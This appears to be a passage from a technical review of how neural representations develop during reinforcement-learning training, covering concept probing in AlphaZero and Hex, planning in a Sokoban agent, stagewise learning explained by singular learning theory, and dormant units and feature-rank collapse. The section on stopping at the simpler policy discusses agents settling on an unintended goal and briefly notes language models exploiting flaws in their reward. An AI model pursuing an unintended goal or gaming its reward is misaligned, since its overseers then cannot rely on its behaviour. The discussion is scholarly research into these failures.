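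The agent's opening moves changed in the same early period. At first the network gave all moves roughly equal probability. Black has twenty possible replies when White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the four common ones together started with 20% of the probability. Between 25,000 and 60,000 updates, their share rose to 80%. The agent's first batch of random games ran out within 250 updates, so using them up doesn't explain the rise. The timing does depend on the training settings, such as how often the program that generates games receives the latest network.

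McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run and report "remarkable consistency" in how the concepts developed. But networks that learn similar concepts at similar times can still play differently. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, two of four runs ended up giving about 90% of the probability to one reply, the Berlin defence, while the other two gave it less than 8% and preferred a pawn move. Experts consider the two replies about equally good, so the difference doesn't mean that some runs understood chess better.

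### Representing a concept and using it

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) tested more directly whether an agent uses the concepts it represents. It studied 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. Players learn patterns that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would join them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other.

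For each of nine such concepts, the team generated 2,500 boards. They compared boards that contained the pattern with an equal number in which the same pieces were scattered at random. They also made a control set by rearranging the cells of every board in the same fixed way, which preserves the information but makes the patterns meaningless in Hex. They subtracted a probe's accuracy on the control boards from its accuracy on the real ones, so that the score excludes patterns the probe could have detected on its own.

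The trained network represented the concepts well by this measure. Probes scored highest in the final layers when the pattern was already connected to the edges, so that using it would win the game. When the pattern would only help later, they scored slightly lower and did best in the middle layers.

To test whether the agent could use the concepts that guarantee a connection, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards for each one. On these boards, the agent wins if it answers the opponent's moves as the concept requires, and otherwise loses. Performance improved about halfway through training, and by the end the agent could use all of these concepts to win. The full agent, which uses search, started passing the tests earlier in training than the network did without search. The correct reply began to stand out in the network's move probabilities before it became the most probable move. For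 the bridge, the network's choices became reliable about 60% of the way through training.

Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers concepts before the network learns to encode them. This fits the training method, since the network learns to imitate the search. But the search may not need a concept to pass these tests. When the opponent blocks one cell of a bridge already connected to both edges, the player can win with a single move, which the search can find by trying moves. The pass rates alone also don't show when the representation formed, because a network can encode a pattern for some time before that pattern affects its choice of move.

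The team found a consistent relationship between the probes and the playing tests, but didn't check whether failing to recognize a pattern on a particular board led to a mistake on that board. Also, in all the winning tests the opponent was about to complete a chain, so an agent could do fairly well by learning to interrupt such chains, although the tested agent's results did differ somewhat between concepts.

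### When a Sokoban agent starts to plan

In Hex and chess, an explicit search supplies plans for the network to imitate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has no search to imitate. The agent plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid, where it must push four boxes onto four targets. Its network has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs them three times before each move, so it can do several rounds of computation on the same board.

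The team looked for two concepts at every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Across the whole board, these directions describe a route for the agent and for each box. In the last layer of the finished agent, probes given the activations at a square and its eight neighbours predicted each of the agent's four directions of movement with an F1 of 0.87. Probes given the same patch of the raw board scored between 0.33 and 0.35. This baseline is somewhat easy to beat, because the activations at a square can contain information from elsewhere on the board.

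Bush and colleagues trained the agent for 250 million steps and saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million. Probe scores rose mostly near the start of this period. After 50 million steps they were still a little below those of the finished agent.

They then asked whether the agent started to benefit from extra computation at about the same time. They made it stand still for the first five steps of each level, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved. On 200 levels designed so that an obvious first push blocks a corridor, the finished agent solved none without a pause and the vast majority with one. Across the checkpoints, the benefit from pausing was strongly correlated with the probe scores in all three layers. It was also related to how much the decoded plan improved between the first and last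 of the 15 rounds. This second relationship is more informative because it connects the benefit to what the network does with the extra time.

Even so, almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so two measures can rise together without one causing the other. The checkpoints also come from a single run, which makes 50 of them much weaker evidence than 50 separately trained agents.

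Bush and colleagues didn't fix the inputs either. Doing so would have been difficult because the concepts concern what the agent will do next, so the correct labels change whenever its behaviour does. They fitted the probes for each checkpoint on 1,000 episodes of that checkpoint's play and tested them on 500 more. Nobody could predict the future moves of an agent that acts almost at random from its activations, so part of the rise in scores may come from the agent's behaviour becoming more predictable.

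The evidence that the plans matter comes from edits to the finished agent. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the directions found by the probes to the activations so that the network would represent the long route as its plan. Edits to the last layer made the agent take the longer path in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. For box routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. These results are convincing for the end of training, but someone would have to repeat the edits at the early checkpoints to show that the same representations produced the benefit from pausing when it first appeared.

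### Ruling out changes in what the agent sees

The problem of changing inputs is easier to solve when an experimenter can replay the agent's actions. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained small agents with PPO to reach a hidden goal at the end of a corridor. The agents had dense layers and one recurrent layer, but no convolutions. Each saw the colour and distance of the walls along 12 lines of sight. A pink wall blocked a shortcut into the corridor in some episodes and was missing in others. The shortcut was open in 10% to 80% of training episodes, depending on the group of agents.

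Liu and Borisyuk tested 36 checkpoints of each agent from the same 50 starting positions, once with the shortcut open and once with it closed. The three things they measured in the recurrent layer developed differently.

The first was how consistently each unit responded to the agent's location. This consistency improved early in training, along with performance when the shortcut was closed, and levelled off while the agents were still learning to use the shortcut.

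The second was how much a unit's response differed between episodes with and without the pink wall. This sensitivity to the wall fell early in training in most groups, and fell less in agents that saw the wall more often. It then grew as agents learned to take the shortcut. By the end, agents that had seen the wall least often were the most sensitive to it, apparently because they had learned to use it as a cue. Some of the increase could reflect a change in behaviour, since an agent that takes the shortcut in one case and the long way round in the other will also face different directions at the same spot.

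The third measure compared activations on the way to the shortcut with activations on the way to the ordinary entrance, while the agent was still outside the corridor. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be activations from the two kinds of route. Liu and Borisyuk paired them up so that the total distance was as small as possible, and computed

$$W = \frac{1}{N D}\,\min_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert u_i - v_j \rVert$$

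where $N$ is the number of pairs and $D$ is the largest distance between any two activations. A higher value means that the network separates the two routes more clearly. This separation rose throughout training. In the agents with the shortcut open 80% of the time, it continued to rise after performance had levelled off at around 2 million steps.

The activations for the two routes could also move apart because the agent's views on them became more different, even if the network still encoded any given view the same way. Early in training, an agent sometimes takes the long route even when the shortcut is open, so it may see no pink wall on either route. A skilled agent takes the long route only when the wall is there.

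To test this, Liu and Borisyuk recorded the actions of one agent that used the shortcut about 60% of the time. They then made every agent carry out those actions at every checkpoint, in episodes with the shortcut open. The environment has no randomness after the start of an episode, so all the networks received identical observations. The separation still increased over training, which means that the networks themselves had changed. But the differences between the groups of agents shrank or disappeared, so changes in behaviour had accounted for part of the original result.

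Liu and Borisyuk interpret the separation as a representation of the agent's planned route. This is less certain because, during the replay, the networks followed a route that another agent had chosen, and they might not have taken it themselves. A recurrent network can also distinguish the two routes by the direction it is facing and what it has recently seen. The experiment shows that the networks got better at distinguishing the routes. Showing that this affects where the agent goes would require an edit like those in the Sokoban experiments.

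### Whether organization comes before skill

McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, argue that a network has to organize its representation before it can learn to act well. They trained agents to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. Some agents learned from camera images with a convolutional network. Others received a compressed description of each image from a separate network already trained to reconstruct images of the scene.

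The team reduced the activations to three dimensions at several points in training and coloured each state by its reward, rather than fitting probes. When the object was always in the same place, the agents given compressed inputs were almost perfect after 10,000 episodes, while the agents given images succeeded about 20% of the time. In the compressed-input networks, states with similar rewards lay close together even before training, when the weights were random. In the image network, this pattern appeared between episodes 5,000 and 10,000.

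The image network is the better test of the claim, because the other networks got their organization from their inputs. Its states became organized about when the agent started to make progress, so the snapshots don't show which came first. The snapshots are also hard to judge by eye. The reward depends on how close the gripper is to the object, so states with similar rewards tend to look similar anyway.

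When the object's position varied, the image agent never learned the task. By episode 5,000, its network gave the same activations for every state. The output layers therefore couldn't distinguish one image from another, which explains why the agent couldn't act sensibly. McInroe and colleagues attribute the collapse to a poor initial representation, but one collapsed network isn't enough evidence to tell whether that or something else in the training caused it.

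### Concepts that the probes miss

A probe can find only the concepts that someone has chosen to look for. If AlphaZero relied on a feature of chess that has no name, none of the plots would show when it appeared. Liu and Borisyuk instead grouped units by their activity, without labels. One group responded to the corner with the goal, and another to the corridor and its ordinary entrance. The first was the most common group early in training and later declined, while the second grew. Nobody had to specify these features in advance, but a person still had to decide what the groups represented.

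A probe may score low on a concept even when the network represents it. Suppose a channel is active wherever the opponent's queen can be captured. A sparse probe may put weight only on the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest, although the channel contains all the information. McGrath and colleagues give this example and note that no particular score marks the point at which a network represents a concept. They find a sudden jump in the score more persuasive than a gradual rise, but admit that this is an intuition.

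A high score can also mislead if the network represents something that accompanies the concept, as the corner accompanied the cheese, rather than the concept itself. The natural way to check is to change only the concept in the input, but this is often impossible in chess. For example, if a threatened queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety also puts the king in check. Editing the activations instead avoids this problem but again risks producing unnatural activations.

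## Why policies can change in stages

Many of AlphaZero's chess concepts became readable within a short stretch of training, and other agents have improved in jumps separated by long plateaus. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, explain such jumps with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. Their theory compares policies by their complexity and by their regret, which is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the policy's own. They prove that an idealized learning process can favor a simple policy with high regret over a complex policy with low regret until there is enough data, and that the switch is then sudden. They also trained a network by gradient descent to see whether it behaves similarly.

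### Measuring how simple a policy is

In this theory, a policy is simple if many settings of the network's weights perform about as well. Take one setting of the weights, and consider all nearby settings whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

$$\text{volume}(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. When the LLC is low, the region shrinks slowly, so the weights can change in many ways without making the policy much worse.

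Suppose a network had only two weights, and its regret was $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings with regret below $\varepsilon$ would form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so the LLC would be 1. If the regret was just $w_1^2$, the second weight wouldn't matter, so the settings would form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and the LLC would be one half. Each weight that matters in this simple way adds one half, so twice the LLC gives an effective number of dimensions, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains. In a real network the weights interact, and the LLC doesn't have to be a multiple of one half.

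### When the more complex policy takes over

The idealized learner uses a generalized form of Bayesian inference. It keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, called the posterior, rather than a single setting. After $n$ recorded episodes, the posterior probability of a setting $w$ is proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nG_n(w)}$, where $G_n(w)$ is the regret estimated from those episodes. Earlier versions of the policy may have produced some of the episodes, so how much each episode counts toward the estimate depends on how likely the policy with weights $w$ would be to take the same actions.

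To compare two policies, one adds up the probability around each. Settings whose regret is well over $1/n$ above the lowest value nearby contribute almost nothing. The total is therefore about $e^{-nG}$ times the volume of settings within $1/n$ of that value, and this volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

$$F_n \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

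The policy with the lower free energy has the higher probability. The regret term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, but the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of that number. A simpler policy can therefore be more probable when there is little data, even if its regret is higher, but the policy with lower regret becomes more probable once there is enough data.

Let policy 1 be simple, with regret $G_1$ and LLC $\lambda_1$, and let policy 2 have lower regret $G_2$ and a higher LLC $\lambda_2$. They are equally probable when

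$$nG_1 + \lambda_1 \log n = nG_2 + \lambda_2 \log n$$

Rearranging this gives the switching point $n^*$:

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}{G_1 - G_2}$$

Elliott and colleagues measured average LLCs of 28.42 and 126.17 for two policies that their agent passed through, a difference of 97.75. If the regret gap between them were 0.01, a number invented for this example, the right-hand side would be 9,775 and $n^*$ would be about 114,000:

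| Episodes | Regret penalty on the simple policy | Complexity penalty on the other | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 900 | Simple |
| 50,000 | 500 | 1,058 | Simple |
| 114,000 | 1,140 | 1,138 | About equal |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 1,193 | Complex |

The switch is sudden because the odds depend exponentially on the difference between the two penalties. Without the smaller terms in the formula, the odds go from about 9,000 to 1 in favour of the simple policy 1,000 episodes before the switching point to about 9,000 to 1 against it 1,000 episodes after. This calculation only illustrates the idealized theory and doesn't predict the training step at which a real network would switch.

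### A mouse that learns in stages

Elliott and colleagues used a simplified version of the cheese task. The mouse moves around an open 11 by 11 grid, or 13 by 13 including the surrounding walls. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted for each step it takes. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the team could calculate the regret of any policy exactly.

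The agent's network has 15 convolutional layers, like the original cheese-maze network, but no critic. Training used REINFORCE, a basic method that makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. A run had 8,138 updates, each based on 9,600 parallel games of 64 steps.

The team varied how often the cheese appeared in a random cell rather than in the top-left corner. They call this fraction $\alpha$. They also varied the discount $\gamma$. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the policy started out random and then typically went through three phases:

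| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.42 | 5.65 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest route to the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.17 | 47.04 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 |

The LLCs come from 25 runs with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$. The team chose these settings because they gave the largest share of runs with two transitions, so the results don't show how common such stages are in general. At each transition the regret fell quickly and the LLC rose quickly, as the team expected from the theory.

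They automatically assigned a checkpoint to a phase if the distance between its action probabilities and that phase's ideal policy was below 15% of the largest possible distance. The threshold matters somewhat. For thresholds between 8% and 16%, the time from phase 2 to phase 3 stayed within a quarter of its original value, but the time from phase 1 to phase 2 grew by up to 43% as the threshold was lowered.

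The team ran 14 or 15 agents for each of 12 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. All reached phase 1 early, whatever the settings. The number of updates before phase 2 closely followed the formula

$$-180.2 + 687.9\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, this is about 740 updates for $\gamma = 0.97$ and 990 for $\gamma = 0.98$. The effect of the discount fits the theory. In phase 1, the mouse wastes moves by walking into walls, and each wasted move reduces the reward by 3% when $\gamma$ is 0.97 and by 2% when it is 0.98. A higher $\gamma$ therefore shrinks the regret gap and should delay the switch.

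The effect of $\alpha$ is harder to explain. Elliott and colleagues argue that placing the cheese randomly more often should give the agent more incentive to leave phase 1, but in their fitted formula it delays phase 2. One possible reason is that going straight to the corner helps most when the cheese is there. When the cheese was in a random cell 60% or 70% of the time and $\gamma$ was 0.99, the agents went directly from phase 1 to phase 3.

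These timings also show that the switching formula doesn't predict when the switch happens in real training. By update 990, the agent has played about 9.5 million games. For the formula to put the switch there, the regret gap between phases 1 and 2 would have to be about 0.00017, which is far too small given how much regret the wasted moves add. With a realistic gap, the formula would put the switch much earlier. The team uses the formula only to predict the direction of change, and the experiment supports only that prediction.

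### What the LLC measurements add

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a network this large exactly, so the team estimated it by disturbing the weights. Starting from a checkpoint, they changed the weights in thousands of small random steps, while two forces pulled the weights towards lower regret and back towards the checkpoint. They then multiplied the average increase in regret by 1,000. An estimate of 28.42 therefore means that regret rose by about 0.028 on average, and 328.69 means about 0.33. Doubling the second estimate gives around 657 effective dimensions, in a network whose layer sizes imply roughly 200,000 weights.

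Regret can't exceed 1 in this task, so an increase of 0.33 is large. Phase 1 may therefore have a low LLC partly because its policy is already bad and has less room to get worse. Elliott and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the LLC was simply a linear function of regret in the 23 runs that went through all three phases, and rejected it ($p \approx 0.0001$). The test doesn't rule out a curved relationship. They also checked the overall size of the weights, which grew steadily during training without matching steps.

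Phase 3 provides better evidence that the LLC measures something besides regret. In every run, the LLC gradually fell during this phase while the policy and its regret barely changed. The team interprets this as gradient descent finding simpler ways to implement the same policy. This is consistent with the free energy formula, which gives more probability to the setting with the lower LLC when two settings have equal regret. *Patterning* (2026) describes the same preference in Bayesian learning as "internal model selection". But the LLC is a single number for the whole network, so it doesn't show which layers or channels changed.

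The team also estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner. Phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret on these levels, so performance does not distinguish them. Even so, the estimate often jumped or changed slope when the agent moved from one phase to the other. This suggests that the LLC can reveal changes that performance on the same levels does not, although these estimates were much noisier than the others.

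### Stopping at the simpler policy

Elliott and colleagues argue that the same trade-off could leave an agent with a goal its designers didn't intend. In the run they show in detail, the agent was still in phase 2 after 2,000 updates. If training had stopped there, the designers would have had a mouse that went to the corner instead of the cheese.

Some arguments for the safety of AI systems assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy and that this policy is safe. According to the free energy formula, a simpler policy can still be more probable whenever

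$$\lambda_{\text{intended}} - \lambda_{\text{simple}} > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\big(G_{\text{simple}} - G_{\text{intended}}\big)$$

After a million episodes, $n/\log n$ is about 72,000. A policy with regret 0.001 higher than the intended policy's could still be more probable if its LLC were more than 72 lower. On this view, the simpler policy is the better choice for that amount of data, so an agent's failure to reach the intended policy need not mean that the optimizer is flawed.

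In the experiment, more training solved the problem, but it wouldn't help if the cheese were always in the corner. The two policies would then have the same regret, and the simpler one would stay more probable. The formula therefore accounts for the problem whether it comes from stopping training too early or from training on levels that don't distinguish the two goals.

The argument depends on the unintended policy being simpler. The measured LLCs support this for a mixture of levels, but the estimates for levels with the cheese in the corner are too noisy to show whether the policy is simpler there. The team also suggests, without testing either idea, that simplicity could help explain why language models exploit flaws in their reward, or why agents trained in many environments might learn to gather resources in all of them.

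### From the idealized process to gradient descent

The largest gap in this explanation, which Elliott and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has proved how the posterior relates to training by gradient descent. As data accumulate, the posterior can move its probability from one region of weights to a distant one. Gradient descent has a single setting of the weights and changes it in small steps, so it may get stuck on a plateau even if the data already favour a better policy.

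The theorem's main condition is that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy, but random outcomes can violate it. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The best expected return is 0.5, but a lucky episode earns 1, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. Many games have similar random events.

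For policies that are only the best in their neighbourhood, such as those in phases 1 and 2, the formula with estimated regret needs a further condition that has to be checked case by case. A version that uses the true regret doesn't need this condition. The theorem also requires the network's output to vary smoothly with its weights, in a strict mathematical sense. The network in the experiment doesn't strictly meet this requirement, because its units output zero for negative inputs, which puts a sharp corner in their response.

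The stages have another possible explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how networks without nonlinear units can learn different patterns in their data at different rates. Gradient descent passes near a series of saddle points, where the loss is nearly flat, and moves from simpler solutions to more complex ones. This would also produce plateaus, sudden improvements and rising complexity, so the mouse's opposing staircases don't clearly favour the Bayesian account. A better test would measure the regret gaps and LLCs for many combinations of settings and check whether their ratio predicts which transitions come later.

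A sudden change in behaviour also doesn't mean that anything inside the network changed suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes transformers in which many components develop gradually and together produce a sharp transition. The same could be true of the mouse's network. All the evidence so far comes from one small environment without inner walls, and from agents without a critic.

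### How value learning shapes features

In agents that do have a critic, the way it learns gives another reason for a representation to change in a particular order. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, studied temporal-difference learning, in which the value targets include the network's own estimates. They first considered a table with one value per state and a policy that never changes. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and let $u_i$ be a pattern of values over the states that one step of movement only multiplies by a number $\mu_i$. These patterns are the eigenvectors of $P$. The error in the value estimates at time $t$ is then

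$$V_t - V^\pi = \sum_i c_i\, e^{-(1-\gamma\mu_i)t}\, u_i$$

where the $c_i$ depend on the starting estimates. Patterns with $\mu_i$ close to 1 disappear slowly.

Suppose a mouse wanders at random between two rooms joined by a door. A pattern that is +1 in one room and −1 in the other hardly changes after one step, because the mouse usually stays in the same room, so its $\mu$ might be 0.98. A pattern that flips sign between neighbouring squares might have a $\mu$ of −0.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 86% of the first pattern would remain after 5 units of time, but less than 0.01% of the second. The remaining error would increasingly reflect the layout of the rooms. This happens even without any reward, but not when the targets are complete returns from finished episodes, because all patterns then disappear at the same rate.

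In such a table, the large-scale structure of the value function therefore becomes accurate last. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that neural networks usually learn in the opposite order, picking up general patterns before memorizing details. Lyle's related thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), argues that the unstructured targets early in training make deep reinforcement learning agents prone to memorization.

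Lyle and Rowland extended the result from values to features by giving a network many output heads, each predicting the value from the same shared features. They assumed that there were infinitely many heads, that the heads had fixed random weights, and that training could adjust each state's features independently. They also ignored sampling noise and differences in how often the agent visits each state. Under these assumptions, with no reward, the features come to span the slowest patterns of $P$, so they represent the large-scale layout of the environment under the current policy. The features also shrink towards zero, so an agent that goes a long time without reward risks losing its representation.

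In the theory, training the heads to predict the values of randomly generated rewards prevents this collapse, and the features converge to the patterns that best account for those values. Lyle and Rowland added these predictions to a version of DQN and tested it on Atari. The modified agent generally did well when rewards were rare, notably in Montezuma's Revenge. It also improved in games with frequent rewards, which they hadn't expected, though it was unstable in Seaquest. These tests measured performance, so they support the practical advice more than the claims about which features form.

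A more direct test of the features used a small environment with four rooms. When the heads' weights were fixed and there were many more heads than features, the features developed as the theory predicted. The theory failed when the heads could also learn, as they do in a normal agent. In that case, one feature first came to resemble a smooth pattern across the rooms but later turned into the least smooth pattern of all.

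*Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) lets the heads change but assumes that they always fit the current features perfectly. It proves that, for an agent that predicts its future visits to every state, and under conditions similar to the earlier ones, any set of features other than the slowest patterns is unstable. This doesn't prove that training reaches the slowest patterns. The paper also shows that features learned from complete returns are usually different. The two kinds match when the prediction tasks are suitably independent and every move is as likely as its reverse, which isn't the case for a mouse that heads for the cheese.

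In one example, the representation drifts throughout training even though the environment and the policy are fixed. Three states form a ring, and the agent always moves from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and back to the first. One pattern gives all three states the same value. The other two patterns mix with each other at every step, so a network can only keep both or neither. A network with two features cannot represent the constant pattern as well as this pair, so its features keep rotating for as long as training continues.

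*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses actual gradient steps in a small nonlinear critic, without assuming that it ever fits its targets perfectly. The paper constructs environments in which an episode has $H$ steps and the value at each step depends on products of the observed numbers, which the critic has to discover. When only the last step gives a reward, useful targets spread back by one step per update, as usual with one-step targets. These targets are still inaccurate, but they contain enough information for the earlier critic to start forming the right features.

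They also compared a full update with one that changed only the output weights. On average, the full update moved the critic's prediction $2(d+1)$ times as far towards the correct pattern, where $d$ is the number of observed values. With 10 values, that is 22 times. But these agents act at random while they learn, and they have a separate critic for each step of the episode, whereas an ordinary agent uses the same weights for every step.

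## How much of the network stays in use during training

Researchers usually fix the number of layers, channels and weights before training starts. In many agents, though, the effective network, meaning the part that still affects the output and can still learn, shrinks during training. Some units stop responding to anything, and others respond so similarly that they add little. Value targets built from the network's own estimates influence the order in which features form, and they also seem to cause much of this loss.

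### Counting dormant units and independent directions

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by how active it is compared with the rest of its layer. For unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the unit's activation for input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over a sample of inputs. A unit is dormant if its score is no higher than a chosen threshold. Suppose four units have mean activations of 2.0, 1.0, 0.98 and 0.02. The layer's average is 1.0, so the last unit has a score of 0.02 and counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.025. At a threshold of 0, only units that output zero for every input in the sample would count. Researchers have used thresholds from 0 to 0.5, so percentages from different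 papers are often not comparable.

Feature rank measures how many independent directions the activations use. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the activations of the last hidden layer in a table $\Phi$, with one row per input and one column per unit. The singular values of this table, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$, measure how strongly the activations extend along each of $d$ perpendicular directions. The rank is the smallest number of directions that together account for 99% of the total:

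$$\text{rank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\}$$

Singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1 add up to 16.1. The first two account for 93.2% of that total and the first three for 99.4%, so the rank is 3. Four units whose outputs always match would have a rank of only 1, although none of them would be dormant.

Neither number directly measures plasticity. According to *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026), a network has lost plasticity when further training improves its performance less effectively than it would improve a new network's. Testing this directly means giving both networks the same training and comparing how much they improve.

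### How researchers noticed the decline

Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on fixed sets of recorded Atari play. After an initial period of learning, the rank fell, and the final features often used only 20 to 100 of 512 possible directions. A dataset four times as large did not prevent this. When agents collected their own data, those that made more updates per step of play lost rank sooner and performed worse. DQN normally makes one update every four steps, and the harm from updating more often limits how much an agent can learn from a given amount of experience.

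In small grid worlds, researchers could calculate the optimal values exactly and check how well a linear function of the network's features could reproduce them. The error grew as the rank of the features fell, and by the end of training the network could not predict the optimal values at all.

In 2022, Lyle used the term "capacity loss" for a network's declining ability to fit new target functions during training. In a sequence of digit-prediction tasks, the decline was greatest in small networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative. The same year, Nikishin and colleagues saw performance collapse when agents made many updates per step. According to Sokar and colleagues, Nikishin's group attributed the collapse to overfitting to the agent's earliest experience, which they called "primacy bias", and periodically reset part of the network to counter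 it.

Sokar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the share of dormant units in DQN rises steadily during training. Most units that became dormant stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not affect the agent's performance. The team also trained two networks, a new one and an old one with many dormant units, to copy the outputs of a well-performing agent. The new network kept improving, while the old one got worse and gained more dormant units. This is good evidence that the old network had lost plasticity, but it doesn't show that the dormant units caused the loss, because earlier training had also changed the network's other weights.

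PPO agents have similar problems, though their developers often consider PPO more stable. Moalla and colleagues (2024) described collapsing representations in PPO. Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues also observed collapse and dormant units during long PPO training in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026). In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), the share of dormant units in PPO networks rose over a series of tasks in every setting that used ReLUs. The robot-arm network from 2021 that gave identical activations for every state is an extreme case, with a rank of 1.

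### What moving targets do

Sokar and colleagues tested whether moving targets produce dormant units by training an image classifier, whose targets they could control. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell during training. When they shuffled the labels from time to time, it rose, with a sharp increase after each shuffle. They also trained an agent on a fixed set of recorded play, and dormant units still accumulated, so changes in what the agent sees don't seem to be the main cause. When they replaced the agent's usual targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant units fell.

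Kumar and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the targets contribute to low feature rank. The rank collapsed even when they started each round of value learning from new random weights, and it also fell when the policy never changed. It did not collapse when the network learned from complete returns, which don't depend on its own estimates. The effects of earlier training on a network's weights therefore can't fully explain low rank, because even a new network learns low-rank features from targets that an earlier network helped to produce.

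Their theory explains this in two steps. Within a round, gradient descent makes large singular values grow faster than small ones, so the network learns a somewhat simplified version of its targets. The next round's targets come partly from that version, so the new network simplifies them again. New rewards can add detail, but once the estimates are close to their final values, each round of targets adds little and the rank keeps falling. The proof of the second step uses linear networks and assumes that gradient descent acts like a penalty on rank, so it doesn't show that this happens in a real DQN.

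*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that learning can slow down. If an agent stores all its experience, episode number $k$ makes up only $1/k$ of the data when it arrives. The network already fits the older data, so the learning signal from the new episode shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. The result covers only the last step of an episode, where the target is just the reward. Many agents also delete old experience, which would eventually stop the shrinking. Wu and colleagues address the problem by sampling recent experience more often, with a weight that falls steadily with age down to a minimum. They report better learning with three algorithms.

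### Why units die after the convolutional layers

If a ReLU unit's weighted inputs sum to a negative number for everything the agent encounters, the unit receives no gradient, so its weights stop changing. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied how this happens in Atari agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. Only the layers after them learned, and the first of these was a dense layer of 64 units.

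Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes. Suppose the background contributes −5 to a unit's total, while the ball and paddles can change the total by at most 0.5. The total is then always negative and the unit is dead from the start. Norton measures this risk by the offset of the layer's inputs,

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \text{mean} \rVert}{\sqrt{\text{total variance}}}$$

which is the distance of the average input from zero, divided by how much the inputs vary around that average. For Pong, the median offset across random encoders was 27.54.

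The number of inputs to a unit may also affect whether it stays in use. Adam, a common optimizer, changes each weight by at most about the learning rate in one step. At Norton's learning rate of 0.00025, a unit with 3,136 inputs of about 1 each could see its total move by 0.78, compared with 0.016 for a unit with 64 inputs. A large step can push the first unit's total below zero for every screen. In Breakout, the layer with 3,136 inputs per unit lost a median of 75% of its units, while the next layer, with 64 inputs per unit, lost 27%. Norton considers this weaker evidence than the results for the offset.

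Changing these conditions kept more units alive, but it didn't always improve learning:

| Game | Change | Live units, of 64 | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Subtract the average screen | From 3–6 to 59–63 | All agents reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps; none did in 50 million without it |
| Breakout | Subtract the average screen | From a median of 16 to 27 | No clear improvement in average score |
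| Breakout | Divide the layer's learning rate by 49 | From 9–26 to 36–46 | Lower scores |

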